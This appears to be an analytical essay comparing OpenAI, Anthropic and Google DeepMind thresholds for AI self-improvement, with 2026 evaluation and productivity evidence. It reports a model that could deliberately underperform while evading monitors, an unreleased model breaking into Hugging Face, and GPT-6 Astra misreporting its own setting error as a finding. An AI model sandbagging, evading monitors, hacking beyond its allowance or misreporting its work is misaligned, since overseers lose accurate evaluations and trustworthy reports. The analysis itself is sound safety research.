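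All three companies have set thresholds for AI that does AI research. Some are ability thresholds, which a model crosses when it can do a particular research job, and others are acceleration thresholds, which it crosses when it speeds up AI progress by a certain amount. The ability thresholds resemble parity with humans, while the acceleration thresholds are closer to the faster-than-human threshold.

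### An assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI's example is making the step from its model o1 to its successor o3 in four weeks.

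When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI only has to tighten security around it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, because new risks might appear faster than its staff could find them.

Until April 2025, OpenAI treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy, which also covered an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It then made self-improvement a separate category because it saw a sudden, hard-to-track acceleration as a distinct danger that needed its own tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework again because it no longer fitted the systems being built. OpenAI's ratings in November still used High and Critical.

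### From a junior researcher to whole teams

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could cross either by its ability to do research work or by how much it accelerated AI progress. In March 2025, version 2.1 split this threshold in two. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

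Anthropic quantified the second phrase using effective training compute, which includes the gains from better algorithms. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year for the leading models between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years of growth at that rate in a single year, roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

The policy changed more substantially in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its automation threshold covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, in AI or in other fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power. This is a much higher bar than the work of one junior employee, and it again combines ability and acceleration in one definition.

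By GovAI's account, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 also dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, according to the online summary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July 2026 with version 3.4.

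### Google DeepMind's condition on cost

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has made cost part of an automation threshold. In its first framework, from May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the higher level was AI that could fully automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs". By September 2025, in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, it was AI that could automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

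The newer condition applies Grace's cost parity to a team. It is easier to meet but implies a smaller change, because the same budget buys far less AI work at the human price than at a fraction of it, as in the example of the field of 1,000 researchers.

The acceleration level also changed, and now depends on a measured speedup rather than a predicted one. In 2024 it covered a model that could speed up research considerably, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 3.0 it covers a model that has been used to speed up AI development, making progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

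Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that this version merged the rules on machine-learning research with those on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The version also added "tracked capability levels", which Google DeepMind (2025) applies only in some areas.

### How far apart the thresholds are

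Davidson and Houlden's formula allows a rough comparison of these levels. It gives extra speed more weight than extra researchers. The table combines this formula with *AI 2027*'s even split of normal AI progress between software and compute. For OpenAI's High level, the table treats the assistant as equal to the researcher.

| Threshold | Overall AI progress | Software progress | Number of human-speed workers needed | Speed needed with no extra workers |
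|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | 2 times | 3 times | 39 times | 9 times |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2024 example) | 2 times | 3 times | 39 times | 9 times |
| OpenAI, Critical (acceleration) | 5 times | 9 times | 1,500 times | 81 times |

On these assumptions, a model at OpenAI's High level speeds up AI progress by only about a tenth, which would be hard to notice from outside. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's figures match each other, although one company counted all progress and the other only algorithmic progress. Either could be reached by replacing each researcher with one equally good AI working at nine times human speed. OpenAI's Critical level is far higher. The formula is uncertain, so the larger numbers are only a guide, but the gap between High and Critical is clearly very large, and OpenAI has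 no level in between.

### Testing before release and measuring afterwards

OpenAI calls the superhuman research agent a "leading indicator" and the fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator". A company can test a model's ability before releasing it or letting its own researchers use it widely, but it can measure an acceleration only once it is under way.

AI could advance a long way during the delay. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have to watch progress run at five times the 2024 pace for thirteen weeks before it could be sure the lagging indicator had been met. By then it would have made as much progress as 65 weeks would have brought at the 2024 pace, or about three generations of models in its own example. Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold partly avoided this problem because Anthropic could act on a projection, though it then had to rely on the projection being right.

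Measuring an acceleration also doesn't show what caused it. Effective training compute grows when a developer buys more chips, so a surge in spending could produce a thousandfold increase with little help from AI. To attribute the increase to AI, a company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which becomes harder as its staff forget how to work without it.

Ability tests have different weaknesses. Passing a test of a junior researcher's work doesn't show how many copies of the model the company can run, or how fast. A model may also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. OpenAI did not find that the model had done this unprompted in its self-improvement tests, but a low score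 is good evidence that a model is below a threshold only if the model was trying to do well.

An acceleration measure is harder to fool in this way, because a model that does useful research speeds up the company even if it does poorly on tests. But a company that relied on acceleration alone would get its first warning after the explosion had begun, so the two kinds of threshold are more useful together.

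### What the companies have found

In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below High for self-improvement. It used five tests:

- fixing bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments;
- writing fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware;
- speeding up the training of a small language model;
- improving an existing model with further training;
- competing in machine-learning contests.

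Of these tests, fixing bugs is the closest to a researcher's daily work. Each of the 41 bugs had taken experienced researchers between hours and days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78 per cent, equivalent to fixing 32 of them, which was below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model has reached its High threshold. In the small training test, the model has a single H100 GPU and must reach a target in as little time as possible. The best human solution cuts the time by 72 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautioned that the test does not show whether a model could design and run training at the largest scale.

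In all five tests, someone else has chosen the goal. The tests therefore reveal little about research taste, which the AI Futures Project considers decisive for the later part of a takeoff, and are better suited to detecting an AI assistant than a superhuman AI scientist.

Five days after OpenAI published that rating, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company said its AI agents now did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. Taken literally, that is equivalent to three assistants per researcher, more than High requires. Either much of the agents' work was worth less than a good engineer's, or the tests lagged behind what agents were already doing at OpenAI. The first explanation is probably at least part of the answer, since agents can spend a lot of time on work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

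OpenAI changed its rating ten weeks later. Its November system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz 2026), rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and its companion model Sol below High. OpenAI described Astra as the first such model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier. Unreleased models matter more for self-improvement than for most dangers, because a model can speed up AI research without leaving the company. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the result but doubts that its extra monitoring will be enough when it matters most.

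According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, Anthropic judged in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the junior-researcher threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. If METR's November estimate is right and Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, the company is near the pace in its old definition of AI R&D-5, though the two estimates may use different baselines. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of Google's critical levels.

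### Companies that grade themselves

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI itself decides whether it has crossed its threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested it for biological and cyber risks and for deliberate underperformance, but none tested it for self-improvement. In the published tests for GPT-6 Astra, the research organisation SecureBio examined the model's biological abilities and the security company Irregular examined its hacking, but all five self-improvement results came from OpenAI.

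Companies have a practical reason to judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, because the most realistic tests use their private code and experiments. But an independent evaluator working inside the company could see those too, and a developer has a strong commercial interest in finding that it has not reached a level at which it has promised to stop. The outside analysis of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework found that the company still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has rules for outside review of its risk reports, covering how reviewers are chosen and what access they get, but the safety organisation SaferAI had lowered its score for the policy from 2.2 to 1.9 when version 3.0 came out.

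The same critic of OpenAI complains that the framework never defines "superhuman". Current models beat people at many narrow parts of research, so OpenAI could say at almost any point that a model was or wasn't a superhuman research scientist. The threshold of a fivefold speed-up is much more definite, but it comes late.

The framework also doesn't specify which safeguards would be good enough for development to resume after a Critical rating. OpenAI has faced that question once, in August 2026, when it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. One of its unreleased models had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reported that the company paused about two weeks of training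 intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, confirmed the Critical rating and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing that it would rewrite the framework.

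## What the AI systems of 2026 show about ability and speed

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky assumed that AI would first equal a human researcher and later work several times as fast. Language models have developed in nearly the opposite order, writing text faster than anyone can speak years before they could do much of a researcher's job. They still do some parts of that job better than people and other parts worse.

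Models also differ in their strengths. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's capability index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These scores compare models with one another, but two studies from the autumn of 2026 compared models with people on research work, and their findings seem to conflict.

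### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a person or model, given a research problem, chooses experiments and learns from the results. It uses eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model or defending a model against hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had participants only describe each experiment. The same coding agent then wrote every participant's programs, ran them on a single H100 and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of H100 time over at most five days.

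Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. If that attempt took 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

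The multiplier measures ability rather than serial speed, because the budget counts only the hours when the chip is busy. A researcher can think slowly between experiments without using any of the budget. Fast thinking may still help indirectly. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking during each experiment until it wrote 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. Producing that many tokens takes 22 minutes at 150 tokens a second, but would take a person speaking three tokens a second more than 18 hours. The extra thinking raised the model's multiplier by 38 per cent and its cost by 53 per cent, though the interval for the gain includes zero.

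On these tasks, the models were also cheaper than experts before they were as capable, whereas Grace had warned that AI might match human ability years before it matched the human price. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert. The earlier Opus 4.8 also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert, though its multiplier was only 0.84.

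The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Recent models therefore get to a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has continued to double about every 15 months.

TasteVal leaves out a large part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Every experiment fits on one chip, while leading companies run many large experiments at once. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the researcher knows what counts as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never had to work without a score.

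The models' work was not very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to compare 540 submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. But it found none in the experts' submissions either, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little time for anybody to invent much. Judging results was a clearer weakness. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake random variation for improvement.

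Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, whose results depend heavily on how quickly AI acquires research taste. With Kokotajlo's settings, the chance that improving taste alone would cause an explosion rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, which nobody has measured.

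### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders scored each result on the criteria they would use to judge an employee. A score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

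In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warned in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this did not mean AI was 65 per cent of the way to doing the job. The models may have earned their points on the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

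In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, although two of them led Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models did match a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them check themselves.

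The result slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered and keeps those it still fails. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step. But the remaining tasks are still part of the job, and Epoch still needs people to do them.

TasteVal and Epoch's study are more consistent than their headlines suggest. In TasteVal, someone else chooses the problem, a separate program writes the code, and a score shows whether each idea worked. Epoch's tasks require the worker to decide what matters and notice when something has gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the pilot experiment was a failure of this kind of judgment.

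An AI's speed also helps less when its work needs correcting. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking and fixing an AI's draft takes four. The AI can then make the employee at most two and a half times as fast, even if the draft appears instantly.

### How much faster people work with AI

The best way to measure such gains is a randomized controlled trial, in which workers are allowed to use AI on some tasks but not others, chosen at random. METR (2026) reviewed two such trials with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, from early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers thought AI was helping them, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

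The second trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI, so the trial missed tasks that AI made ten times as fast.

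Trials have become harder to run as AI has become more useful, so most of the 2026 figures come from surveys. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The value estimates were lower because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of two days, even though the project hardly needed one.

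Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's employees, who knew about the overestimates in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at published work by two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

AI companies report larger numbers. Staff at Anthropic said the company's Mythos model made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing, and judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk.

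OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports about three agent workdays for every human workday, but gives several reasons not to read this as a tripling of research. The figure is based on how long agents run, which avoids relying on anyone's opinion but doesn't measure how useful the work is. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures because other steps would limit it.

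### From a faster task to faster progress

Speeding up one task a lot can speed up the whole job by much less. Suppose a researcher works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them writing code. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, it takes four hours, and the week's work takes 34. The researcher is then 50/34, or about 1.47, times as fast.

Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, software progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.21, the square root of 1.47. If software accounts for half of AI progress, the fivefold gain that the researcher sees speeds up the company's overall AI progress by only 11 per cent.

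The reverse calculation makes METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled more striking. The estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

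Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for better software alone to double the pace of overall progress. Software would have to improve two to three times as fast, and the researchers' speedup would have to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easier discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace, Cotra put the speedup needed by now at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

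Anthropic had argued that a doubling would take far more than this, roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, or about 40-fold if that gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. The two estimates may differ because a gain in productivity can be like having either faster researchers or more of them. The table applies Davidson and Houlden's formula to both readings, with software again accounting for half of progress.

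| Gain in researchers' output | Where the figure comes from | Overall progress if AI makes researchers faster | Overall progress if AI acts like extra researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Top of the range in METR's survey | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff on Mythos | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | Informal reports from Anthropic staff | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 40 times | Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling needs | 3.7 times | 2.0 times |

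Anthropic's figure is about right if AI acts like extra researchers, and much too high if it makes the existing ones faster. Cotra argued that it makes them faster, and compared the effect to living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. That comparison fits an assistant that answers at once better than it fits many agents that someone has to supervise, and Anthropic's researchers probably have both.

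On either reading, a twofold gain, the most that METR's survey supports, could not have doubled Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's staff may gain much more than the people surveyed, since they use stronger, unreleased models and reported later in the year. AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than the 80 per cent METR guessed. The match between Cotra's ten and the staff's twelve is weak support, because Cotra inferred the ten from the acceleration itself and the twelve is the kind of self-report that proved unreliable in 2025.

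The doubling is uncertain too. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

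### Fermat's Last Theorem in thirty hours

Mathematics shows what fast AI can do when it can check its own work. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Linford (2026), *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in 1994, and it draws on so much advanced mathematics that rewriting it for a computer to verify is an enormous job. A project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London set out to do this in 2024 with five years of funding, and at first aimed only to reduce the theorem to results already known in the 1980s.

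Since Wiles had already found a proof, the achievement shows speed and persistence more than originality. A model that left a mistake in one step out of a thousand could never have finished. A proof checker finds such mistakes quickly and reliably, so the model can try again at once without asking anybody.

Other kinds of research allow far fewer attempts. If each check takes a minute, 30 hours allow 1,800 attempts. If scoring takes ten minutes, as in TasteVal, 30 hours allow 180, even if the experiments take no time. If the only real test is a week-long training run, 30 hours are not enough for a single result.

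Many research questions also have no automatic check. A program that verifies proofs would have rejected a faulty step, but GPT-6 Astra had no similar check to show that its missing answers came from its own settings. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, which also suggests that such feedback matters. Some AI research can be checked automatically, as proofs can, such as making a program run faster on a given chip, and the speed seen in mathematics probably carries over to that work. It is much harder to check a decision about which line of research will still work at a hundred times the scale.

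### Parity one task at a time

AI reaches parity with humans on different tasks at different times, and on a whole job only when it has reached parity on every task in it, so this evidence doesn't give a single date for parity. In 2026, AI overtook the best experts at choosing experiments for small, well-defined problems. It also became able to produce a simple chart that Epoch would accept, but not a piece of research that Epoch would accept.

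On most of these tasks, AI that matches human ability does not need years more to exceed human speed. Epoch started handing over chart-making once Fable 5.1 could make acceptable charts, without waiting for a faster model. Anthropic also offers customers Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Yudkowsky's series starts with an AI that equals a researcher and works at exactly human speed. Such an AI may never exist, because language models are fast long before they can do the whole job.

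On the hardest tasks, AI could still reach human-level ability before it becomes faster than humans. If an AI can match a good researcher's judgement only by writing millions of tokens about each decision, it might be no faster than the researcher, and expensive to run. Speeding it up would then take more chips or better software, as in the older forecasts.

Faster progress has also come before full automation. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its current policy. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Most of the acceleration comes from AI that helps researchers. According to a summary of METR's findings on the website Globaia, AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant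 contributions to the most important parts of model training.

This makes Bostrom's crossover hard to locate. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, removing it would cut their output by nine-tenths, so AI seems to contribute most of the research. But so do the researchers, since removing them might stop it almost completely. Bostrom's calculation adds the AI's effort to everyone else's. When each depends on the other, their contributions multiply, and it makes little sense to ask which supplies more than half.

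Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their trend with the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that if AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, algorithmic progress can sustain itself under most of the model's estimates of how much it helps to have better researchers. If a third of the money still goes to people, it can do so only under the more favourable half of those estimates, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.
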